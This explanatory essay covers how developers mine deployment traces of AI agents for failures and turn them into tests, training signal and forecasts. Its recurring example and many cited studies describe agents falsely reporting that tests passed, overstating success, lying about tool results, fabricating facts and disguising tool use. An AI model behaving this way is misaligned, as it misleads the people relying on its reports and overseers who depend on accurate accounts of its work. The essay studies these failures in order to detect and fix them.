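# Turning the failures of deployed AI models into tests and training signal

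## What the loop is and where the idea comes from

Developers can improve a deployed AI model by turning its failures into tests and training signal. A language model mostly stops learning when training ends, because its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes, stay fixed until the developer releases another version. Meanwhile, people give it work that nobody anticipated, and some of that work goes wrong. The software that runs the model can keep a trace of each session, which records in order the instructions, messages, tool calls (commands the model issues, for instance to open a file or run a program) and results. A developer who finds a failure in a trace can rebuild it as a test, change the model until it passes, check that nothing else broke, and release the new version, whose sessions then produce new traces.

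Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, counts more than 20 startups with some version of this loop at the core of their business. Much of the loop's appeal is that it helps with maintenance. Without it, a failure usually leads only to a closed support ticket or a patched instruction, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back.

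### One failure, followed around the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a model that uses tools to work through a programming task over many steps) to fix a bug in a function that reads dates. The agent edits four lines and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass, but it never ran the tests.

If the product stores the conversation but not the tool calls, no one can tell the false report from a true one. Inspecting the finished code isn't enough either. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a session from its outcome. A booking agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the coding case, the fix might even be correct, but the agent's report that the tests passed would still be unfounded because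 it never ran them.

Next, somebody has to find this trace among thousands. The programmer may complain, or a script may search for sessions whose last message mentions passing tests although no test command comes before it. Either way, this stage produces a set of traces that share a fault.

The developer turns each of these into a test case, a fixed input with a way of grading the response, that can be rerun on any model. A full version restores the code as it stood and repeats the programmer's request. A simpler version cuts the trace just before the final report and has the new model write that report. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and automated systems such as *TraceDance* (2026) now build whole collections of test cases, called evaluation suites, from deployment traces. The suite for this fault should also contain sessions in which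 the agent did run the tests and ought to say so plainly, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never claiming anything.

A program can do part of the grading by checking whether a test command appears in the trace. The wording of the report is harder to grade, since even "should be good now" is a kind of claim, so the developer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. One criterion might be that every test result claimed in the report appears in the trace. A second language model, the judge, then grades each response against the rubric.

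The grades can serve as training signal, meaning any information about the direction in which the model should change. The developer makes a change and runs the new version on the suite, on similar failures kept out of the training, and on tasks that the old version handled. A task that the old version handled and the new one fails is a regression. If the results are good enough, the developer releases the new version, perhaps at first to a random share of users for comparison, and starts recording again. Many teams run a smaller version of this loop without training. In its Claude academy, Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a test for it that stays in the suite permanently.

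The example is realistic, though its crudest form has become uncommon. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they did. The record contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the builder said it had completed the task. Six of the nine came from tasks that required building an agent from scratch, and in four of those six the builder vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

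On the other hand, the agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran at least some tests in 99.7% of requests. Current agents seem more often to misstate what a test run showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 claims, 69.3% of its total, as overstated success. In 56 of them, the agent inferred a working result from a narrower check, an error that a script looking for missing test commands would not find. One rebuilt plugin, for example, passed a 19-millisecond start-up test against a mock client, which stands in for the real one.

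### What the developer can change

Much of what an agent does comes from its harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory, so "changing the model" is an imprecise phrase. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) distinguishes the model's weights, the harness that all users share, and added context, such as instructions and memory, that can differ between customers. Developers can use traces to change any of the three. Chase wrote the piece for LangChain, which sells software for collecting traces.

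The smallest change for the agent that never ran the tests is a sentence in the prompt telling it to report only results it has seen. A change to the harness code could block the final message until a test command has run. Memory suits causes specific to one project. If the agent skipped the tests because the database they need wasn't running, a saved note on how to start it may be enough. Training the weights is meant to change the habit itself, so that the change carries over to products whose prompts never mention tests.

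Researchers have tried several of these separately. *Learning on the Job* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and gives the agent tools to search lessons from past customer interactions and save new ones. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) also freezes the weights but lets the model propose revisions to the harness around it. A proposed harness stays separate from the deployed one until an evaluator confirms that it is valid, improves the current case and preserves previously reliable behaviour.

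Gradient Flow expects prompt and memory changes to spread first because they are cheap and easy to inspect and reverse. That seems right, since anyone can read a bad instruction and delete it, whereas a developer who undoes a bad weight update by restoring the old weights also loses whatever else the model learned from it. But an agent may not learn much from a reversible change. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested both kinds of learning on a short stream of puzzle-like tasks, with 200 instances in all. Most harnesses as shipped did not learn measurably from the stream, while a method that trained the weights went on to solve new tasks. Simple expert guidance helped the harnesses memorise much more, so part of the problem was that the default prompts lacked instructions on what to store. The test covers only one domain, and stronger models may do better in it.

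### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

The research field behind all this is continual learning, the study of how a model can keep acquiring new knowledge while retaining what it already has. In the classical set-up, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe it, tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data distribution $D_i$ and its own loss $L_i$ (a number that is high when the model does badly). At step $k$ the model trains on the current task, and the earlier data are gone or available only in part. The aim is nevertheless to keep the total

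$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}[L_i]$$

low, which means doing well on every task so far and not only on the latest.

Ordinary training does not by itself preserve a model's performance on earlier tasks. All tasks share the same weights, so an update that helps with a new task can change weights that earlier ones depend on. When this sharply reduces performance on earlier tasks, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Limiting how much the weights change reduces forgetting, but it also limits how much the model can learn. The usual remedies are compromises, such as mixing old examples into the new training data (replay) or penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

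A product that goes through the loop every month is a continual learner, even if its developer doesn't call it one. Hou and colleagues describe the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text in the same way, because developers now do it in successive stages and versions, and each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established. For example, training an agent hard not to report results for tests it never ran might make it hedge about tests it did run, or make it worse at something unrelated, such as writing database queries. Even when the weights are frozen, a new line in the prompt can spoil behaviour that used to be reliable, though deleting the line should restore it.

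### Two jobs for one test case

A recorded failure can be used to test whether a new version of the model still makes the mistake, or as training material to help remove it. Using the same test case for both purposes makes the test unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. Even if they don't memorise the answers, they will certainly do better than students who never saw them.

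Say the developer has forty traces of the false test report. Training on all forty will raise the agent's score on them, but the developer won't know whether the agent has become more careful in general or has learned to run the test command in those particular projects. Keeping all forty out of training makes the measurement sound but leaves nothing to train on. Developers therefore split the traces and keep a held-out set that they never use for training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models every night on their own work from that day and tested them on fixed tasks that were never used for training. The separate tests showed that a model acting as its own judge first improved and then got worse.

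Recorded failures are hard to split cleanly into training and test sets. Failures of one kind can be scarce, and several may come from the same project, so training on one reveals part of another. A held-out set also becomes less reliable without any training on it, because a developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best score has fitted the prompt to the set. Once an agent passes every case in a suite, the suite no longer shows what to improve. Anthropic suggests keeping it as a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop indicates that something has broken.

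### The early deployed chatbots

Researchers built parts of this loop before the current generation of models existed. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated how satisfied its partner was from the partner's messages. If the estimate was above a threshold, the partner's reply became a new example to imitate. Otherwise, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and learned to predict the answer. The researchers periodically retrained it on everything collected.

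The researchers measured how often the bot picked the right reply out of 20 candidates. Adding the collected material to 20,000 ordinary training examples raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%, but adding it to 131,000 examples raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training on 20,000 corrections helped about as much as training on 60,000 imitated replies, presumably because each correction addressed a mistake the bot had made. Corrections collected after the bot was retrained helped slightly more than older ones. Training the bot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have pleased the partner. However, the partners were paid crowdworkers who had been told to chat naturally and had little reason to mislead the bot.

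In 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public web page where users could give each message a thumbs up or down and explain a thumbs down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that they had collected over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, which they used to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

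About 30% of the participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. Even sincere feedback was noisy. When crowdworkers reread a sample of the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical, they rated 53% of them good. The comparison that Xu and colleagues published covers a single update, and they hoped to do further rounds, although the title of the BlenderBot 3 report describes a chatbot that "continually learns".

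### Why interest grew in 2025 and 2026

The volume of use is part of the explanation. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes programming software, describe 10- to 100-fold growth in the use of coding models and trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from which a developer might extract a training signal. Cursor already trains its Composer model on users' reactions, in cycles of about five hours. A product with that much traffic can record even a rare failure many times in a short period.

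Public benchmarks, meanwhile, were quickly becoming less useful. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, had become a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Reviewers had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, which showed that it had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation,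 as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. Failures from a company's own traces are recent and private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training unless the company included them, but tests built from them can have the same design flaws.

Training also differs from real use. Developers train coding models largely in simulated environments, where the model gets a task and a computer to work on. Jackson and colleagues think the person directing the agent is the hardest part to simulate, and the computer is easier. A simulated task can check whether the date function works, but it usually doesn't include a programmer who reads that all tests pass, believes it, and merges the change.

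## Finding failures in the records of use

A programmer who believes a false test report has no reason to complain about it, so complaints won't lead the developer to that trace. Nor can anyone read every trace once a product has hundreds of thousands of sessions. The developer has to rely on signals, meaning anything in or around a trace that suggests a failure, and every signal misses many failures.

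### Ratings, reactions and later edits

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give the most direct signal, but people rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

The developers' next messages were more informative. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of every message that followed a response, and it labelled about 8% of turns as positive or negative, most of them negative. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model's label was right 75% of the time. It had often mistaken pasted error logs for anger, until the researchers added a step that separates typed text from pasted text. A more basic problem is that sentiment depends on what the user believes. People get annoyed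 at correct answers they don't understand, and the programmer who received the false test report would probably thank the model for it.

Some dissatisfaction hardly shows in the text. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on messages whose writers had reported whether they were dissatisfied. The best detector scored about 33% on area under the precision-recall curve, compared with 17.8% for random guessing (the share of messages labeled dissatisfied) and 100% for a perfect detector.

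People who use coding agents are more outspoken. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers. Those who used Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work at 50.2% of prompts. Pushback is so common that looking for it doesn't narrow a search for failures much, and some of it is presumably ordinary steering.

SWE-chat also links each session to the code that the programmer later committed, and 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into those commits. Whether code survives is weak evidence of whether the agent succeeded or failed. People also throw away experiments that did their job, and they may keep code that they didn't check carefully. When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when human and agent shared the work, but Baumann and colleagues can't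 tell whether the agent did better in the first group of sessions or the user checked less. A false test report may not show up in the edits either, because the programmer leaves the code alone if the fix happens to be right.

### Tool errors and automated review

Failed commands and error messages don't depend on the user's mood, but they are also a poor guide to failure. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, tried to detect failed traces with rules that look only for suspicious step outputs. The rules flagged 56.8% of 44 failed traces in the style of Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system, and 31.0% of 29 failed traces from a simulated shop's customer service. In one of the shop's traces, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose from an order. The agent said it could do that, but the tool cancels only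 whole orders, so the customer lost the entire order. The tool call succeeded, so there was no error to find. Errors also appear in traces that succeed, because agents often recover from a failed command by trying again.

A check written for one fault can work better than a more general monitor. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a completion check caught all seven runs in which an agent silently gave up, whereas more general monitors caught one of three fabrications, though these samples are tiny. Dubey also checks the total an agent states by recomputing it from the tool results the agent received. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to compare the number of passing tests it reports with the test output.

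The developer can have a language model read the traces to find failures that no rule anticipates. The model can review sessions whose users gave no feedback, but it costs more to run than a rule and has its own weaknesses.

### What users notice and models miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether complaints contain information that a model wouldn't get by rereading the answer. The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions and had a model make four corrupted versions of each, 2,000 in total, by introducing errors such as a reversed condition or a missing essential detail. The same model wrote a complaint that a user might make about each corrupted answer. Two other models then each revised every corrupted answer once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000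 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a response.

Gemini 3 Flash, the larger improver, had also inserted the errors. It fixed 86.3% of them without the complaint and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without the complaint and 77.9% with it. On the real conversations, the complaint raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of the two revisions was better. The corrected revision was always the right choice, but when the larger improver had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in only 54.6% of the synthetic cases and 34% of the real ones. In the rest, it called a tie or chose the answer that was still wrong. It did better on the smaller improver's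 revisions (80.9% and 54%), probably because those errors were easier for a strong model to detect. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when it judged Qwen's revisions. It chose the corrected one in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error without the complaint, but only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint.

The title overstates this somewhat, because the larger model fixed 70% of the real problems without any complaint. In the synthetic half, the "user" is a model that already knows the error, so the results show that the information helps but provide little evidence of what people notice. The real conversations provide more evidence of that, but the measurement is less reliable. A model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,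 compared with 0.81 on the synthetic data).

Even so, a developer who relies on model review alone should expect to miss a disproportionate share of the failures that the reviewing model couldn't have fixed. Complaints also need sorting, because a filter model judged that only 47.9% of the real ones would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The others were more like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan.

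### Failures that leave no visible sign

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many failures pass without objection. They had Claude Opus 4.6 annotate 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it found a failure in 62,557 of them. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed. Often the user just left. In other conversations, the answer served a goal the user didn't have, or the user accepted an answer that was confident but wrong. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

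The 79% is a rough figure. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof left those conversations out, the invisible share fell to 50%. A user who leaves after one answer may also have got what they came for. Two annotating models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but both worked from the same summary of each conversation, so their agreement doesn't show that the summaries were accurate.

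Agents that run unattended can fail silently for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator showed normal operation. In one, a logging bug stored an error page where the system expected news, and the model wrote the user a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests, a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The incidents all come from one operator's system, and Wu points out that the count excludes any failure nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

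A failure that leaves no sign doesn't become a test case, so the developer's scores can rise from one version to the next while that failure continues unchanged. It will be found only if someone happens to read the right session or compares the agent's statements with an outside record.

### Searching in two stages

A developer can reduce the work by running a lightweight filter over all sessions and a more careful check on those it flags. This approach is less efficient than it looks, because most failures worth searching for are rare. *TraceDance* also begins by searching deployment traces.

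Suppose that 0.1% of 250,000 sessions contain a false test report, which makes 250 sessions. The filter has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of the sessions with the fault, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. So it finds 225 true cases, but 1% of the remaining 249,750 sessions is about 2,500. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that really have the fault, is only 8%. For a failure rate $p$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

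$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The second check has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and it has to read only about 1% of the sessions.

| | With the fault | Without it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 250 | 249,750 | 0.1% |
| After the filter | 225 | about 2,500 | 8% |
| After the second check | about 214 | about 50 | 81% |

The 81% precision is correct only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models with similar prompts, they are more likely to misjudge the same sessions, and if the second check let through 20% of the false cases, precision would be about 30%. Precision also falls as the product improves. If a fix cut the failure rate to 0.01%, the two stages, with their original error rates, would find about 21 true cases and the same 50 false ones, so precision would again be about 30%.

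In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions in this way for episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or pushed back. The first pass proposed 29,896 episodes, and the second kept 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the kept episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. Even the first pass was right about half the time, largely because such episodes are common.

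The model's false alarms included behaviour it flagged as improper although the programmer had expressed no dissatisfaction, and faults it attributed to the agent that depended on files missing from the log. Whoever writes the second check can include questions about whether the programmer was dissatisfied and whether the alleged fault depends on missing files.

### Random and targeted samples

Because a search finds only what someone thought to look for, Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise keeping some random traces in every batch that a person reads. Each targeted method has a bias. A classifier favours the kinds of problems it was built to detect, negative feedback misses whatever users don't report, and extreme values such as very long traces may be unrelated to quality. Grouping traces by similar content and reading a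 few from each group is more exploratory, but the results depend on the measure of similarity.

Random reading, however, is a slow way to find rare failures. If 0.1% of sessions contain a failure, a random batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and the developer would have to read about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one. Husain and Shankar recommend targeted sampling for such failures, but a targeted batch can't show how common a failure is. In the example above, 81% of the sessions left after both stages have the fault, compared with 0.1% of all sessions.

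Recall is even harder to measure. The filter in the example misses 25 cases among about 247,000 rejected sessions, so a reader would have to go through about 10,000 sessions to find each one. Planting known failures and counting how many the search catches takes less work. Wu tested the assistant system's automatic checks in a similar way, by deliberately breaking whatever a new check was supposed to protect. One check still passed, which led to the discovery that 67 others had been running empty code and passing for months.

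### Sessions that never reach the sample

Much of the public evidence comes from people who agreed to share their sessions, and they are not typical users. Potts and Sudhof used conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the release of their de-identified chats. The programmers in SWE-chat installed a logging tool and published the records. Tang and colleagues combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with chat histories that other programmers had made public. They expect their data to overrepresent early adopters and underrepresent private projects and use inside organisations.

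A company that studies its own product has a similar gap if customers can opt out. Customers with confidential code are probably the most likely to opt out, and if they do, the test suite will contain few of the failures peculiar to large private codebases, however carefully the developer samples the remaining sessions. Missing sessions can also change the average success rating considerably. The recorded sessions in SWE-chat average 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if users had abandoned 10% of all sessions without leaving a record, and each of those scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and that it would be 51.2 if the share were 30%.

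Removing personal data also removes some evidence. Baumann and colleagues run one program that redacts names, email addresses and phone numbers and another that removes passwords and access keys. This protects people, but the cleaned trace may no longer show that an agent failed because it confused two customers or used the wrong key.

### Reading traces before writing criteria

Writing down what a good response looks like and grading traces against it can waste effort on failures that never occur. Lucas Machado Rocha took this approach with a lesson planner at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education non-profit with about a million monthly users. Husain (2026) reports in *Case Study: Putting Evals Into Production* that most of the failures his criteria described never appeared, and his team spent time labelling data it didn't need. The team also built an automatic test for lesson plans that had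 two learning goals instead of one. A change to the prompt stopped the problem.

The alternative is error analysis, in which somebody reads traces, notes what went wrong in each, and then sorts the notes into types. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently described 100 episodes in their own words and agreed on a provisional list of types. A model then labelled all the episodes, and the researchers reread ten from each type to decide which types to split, merge or redefine. By the third round they had little left to change. The final list had seven types of failure, and the most common was breaking an explicit instruction (38.33% of episodes). Inaccurate self-reporting, which includes the false test report, accounted for 22.58%, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of failure fell.

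That is about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions. Yet Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research lab Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Tang and colleagues counted premature claims of success that the programmer then disputed, which would include honest mistakes. A developer has to decide what counts as a failure before using a failure rate in the precision formula.

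It also matters whether failure types describe components or mechanisms. Wu first sorted incidents by the component that failed, but the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated components. Wu then sorted by mechanism, so that one fix could cover many places. However, the mechanism is often missing from the record. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in 26.85% of all episodes, or in 48.17% of those with inaccurate self-reporting. For example, a log may show that the agent never ran the tests, but not why.

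### Finding the step that went wrong

To turn a failed trace into a test, the developer usually needs to find the mistake, which may come many steps before the visible symptom. Phan and colleagues built LiteTrajEval to find it with a single call to a judge. Rules prepared in advance mark each step as normal, a warning or an error. A program then shortens the trace to at most 50,000 characters, trimming the output of normal steps first. The judge reads the shortened trace and returns the steps that may have caused the failure, with reasons.

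LiteTrajEval and AgentRx, which makes several model calls per trace, both used GPT-5-mini to examine the same 73 failed traces from Magentic-One and the simulated shop. Among the traces where it reported a problem, LiteTrajEval came within three steps of 83.1% of the failures that human annotators had marked in the Magentic-One traces and 82.1% of those in the shop traces. AgentRx's figures were 45.4% and 59.2%. The whole evaluation cost $0.42 and took about half an hour with LiteTrajEval, compared with $2.46 and nearly four and a half hours with AgentRx.

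The scoring favours a system that names many steps, because wrong guesses aren't penalised. For the cancelled garden hose, LiteTrajEval listed three steps, including the one the annotators had marked, while AgentRx listed only an unrelated breach of the shop's rules much earlier in the conversation. All 73 traces were also known failures, so the comparison doesn't measure how often LiteTrajEval would flag a step in a session where nothing went wrong. Huawei, where Phan and colleagues work, now runs LiteTrajEval on an agent that diagnoses cloud incidents and produces hundreds of traces a day. Nobody has labelled the faulty steps in those traces, and the team reports only that the results it inspected looked plausible.

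## Replaying the moment before a failure

Once the developer knows which step of a trace went wrong, the easiest test is to cut the trace just before that step and have another model continue. The new model reads everything before the cut, called the prefix, and writes the next turn. A judge then grades that turn. The developer doesn't need to restore the programmer's files or accounts, because nobody carries out the actions the model proposes. The method therefore also works on sessions from private codebases and internal tools that the developer couldn't rebuild.

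### How TraceDance builds its cases

*TraceDance*, a system from ByteDance, does this for undesirable behaviours that a developer describes in ordinary language. ByteDance gathered 252,557 sessions over six weeks from two agent harnesses, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general work such as messaging and scheduling. Most ran on ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 models.

The system turns the developer's description into a search program, a criterion for confirming what the program finds, a rule for where to cut the trace, and a rubric. For 28 families of behaviour, it can reuse specifications that the researchers reviewed by hand. For anything else, a strong model writes a new specification, a second model reviews it, and the system tries it on real traces and revises it. One search program was supposed to find agents that installed a software package without adding it to the project's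 dependency list. The first version matched only sessions in which the agent later edited that list, so it missed the agents that never did. The revision raised the number of matching sessions from 3 to 32.

The search program runs on ordinary processors without calling a model, and looks for signs such as tool errors, keywords and the order of events. For a typical request, it left about 700 candidates. A small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then read a condensed version of each candidate to check whether the behaviour had occurred. The full process produced about 40 test cases. In a comparison on three behaviours with a budget of 10 million tokens, this two-stage search found an average of 57 confirmed sessions, compared with 37 for keyword search and 17 when the small model read sessions directly.

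When the small model read sessions directly, it found 67 cases of an agent giving reassurance while a problem remained unsolved. The search program would have caught only 42 of them. It looked for reassurance after a tool error, so it missed cases where the user had reported the problem.

Where to cut depends on which decision the developer wants to test. *TraceDance* has three kinds of cut:

| Cut | Where the prefix ends | What the next turn reveals | Example, with mean pass rate |
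|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Before the agent acts | What the model does | Making changes nobody asked for, 18.5% |
| Failure | After an error, before the agent's response | How the model handles the error | Repeating a failed call unchanged, 25.0% |
| Claim | After the work, before the agent's report | What the model says about the work | Saying tests passed without running them, 37.0% |

The false test report is a claim case. The prefix contains the programmer's request, the code the agent read and its four-line edit, and ends just before the agent reports that all tests pass. The new model might run the tests, or it might describe the edit and admit that it hasn't tested it. A sensible rubric accepts both responses and gives the lowest score to a model that reports passing tests without running them.

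A trace makes a valid case only if the turn that the system removes shows the fault and the prefix contains the information needed to respond well. If the harness had trimmed the part of the session that showed whether any tests ran, no model could determine what to report. The prefix must also end before the agent makes the decision being tested, so a cut just before the final report is too late if the agent had already announced passing tests two messages earlier. The system also removes the original model's private reasoning from the prefix, since it could mislead the new model.

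Three models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) score each response from 0 to 5 against the rubric, and the response passes if the average score is at least 4. On a sample, this panel scored somewhat more leniently than human annotators.

The final set has 107 benchmarks containing 4,125 cases. Two annotators independently checked 100 of the cases, and in 84 both confirmed that the original agent had shown the requested behaviour. Nine frontier models passed 26.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 22.9% to 33.5%. On the 97 cases of the false test report, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 60.2% of the time and no other model passed more than 39.5%. The models passed only 9.4% of the time on 41 cases that required them to rerun their checks after editing code. Perhaps avoiding a false claim is easier for them than going back to do the check.

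These pass rates understate how often the models avoided the original kind of mistake, because a response can avoid it and still fall short of the rubric. Only 38.1% of the failed responses showed the behaviour the benchmark tests for, while 57.0% avoided it but handled the situation poorly in some other way. Given the pass rate, this means roughly 28% of all responses repeated the original kind of mistake.

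### Why recorded failures cannot give a failure rate

Even that 28% isn't an estimate of how often agents make these mistakes in use. Every case is in the suite because some agent failed it, and language models don't respond the same way every time.

Suppose the coding agent makes a false test report in 20% of runs on any task, and the developer looks at 1,000 sessions. About 200 contain the failure and go into the suite. If the developer reruns the same model on those 200 cases, it will pass about 160. Because all 200 were failures when the developer collected them, the pass rate appears to rise from 0% to about 80% even though the model hasn't changed.

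How large the false improvement is depends on how the failures are spread over the cases. Let $q$ be the probability that the model fails a given case. Cases enter the suite in proportion to $q$, so the probability that a recorded failure happens again is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}.$$

If $q$ is 0.2 for every case, this comes to 0.2, which gives the 80% pass rate above. If the model instead always fails a fifth of the cases and never fails the others, this comes to 1, and the unchanged model passes none of its recorded failures. Both models fail 20% of the time in use. A model with that failure rate could therefore score anything from 0% to 80% on its own recorded failures, so the developer can't infer the failure rate from the score.

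Rerunning the old model on the suite several times gives a fairer baseline, but this only corrects for luck. The suite still contains the old model's weak points and not the new model's, so a new version that fails just as often overall, but on different tasks, will look better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI expected earlier models to score lower on a set of adversarial prompts because the prompts were designed to get past those models. The card also warns that, for its tests built from difficult production conversations, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

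The ByteDance researchers also checked whether the newer Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro did unusually badly on their prefixes, since most of these came from Doubao models. They found no such disadvantage and could rule out one larger than about 3 percentage points. However, they didn't include Doubao Seed 2.0, the main source of the failures, among the nine models they tested, so the results don't show how often it would have repeated them.

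A suite of recorded failures can still be a good guide to what needs fixing. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI reports that improving its models' scores on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

### Forecasting from ordinary conversations

To estimate how often a new model will fail, the developer has to choose prefixes without regard to how the sessions turned out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with a method called Deployment Simulation. They sample user messages at random from conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and have the candidate model write the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then settle on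 a grading prompt for each kind they want to track and use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and the sample excluded business customers and Codex, the company's coding agent. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes.

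The study compares representative prefixes with recorded failures fairly directly, because OpenAI already had a suite of hard prompts taken from production conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The hard prompts covered only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. In 13 cases, the rate of one category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where the models had given no unsafe answers, so the suite could not detect a change. For the 14 smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

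The simulation also gives actual rates. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others very bad (all figures are per 100,000 responses):

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

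Lying about tools, which includes inventing tool results, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had performed a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21, and assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been more accurate.

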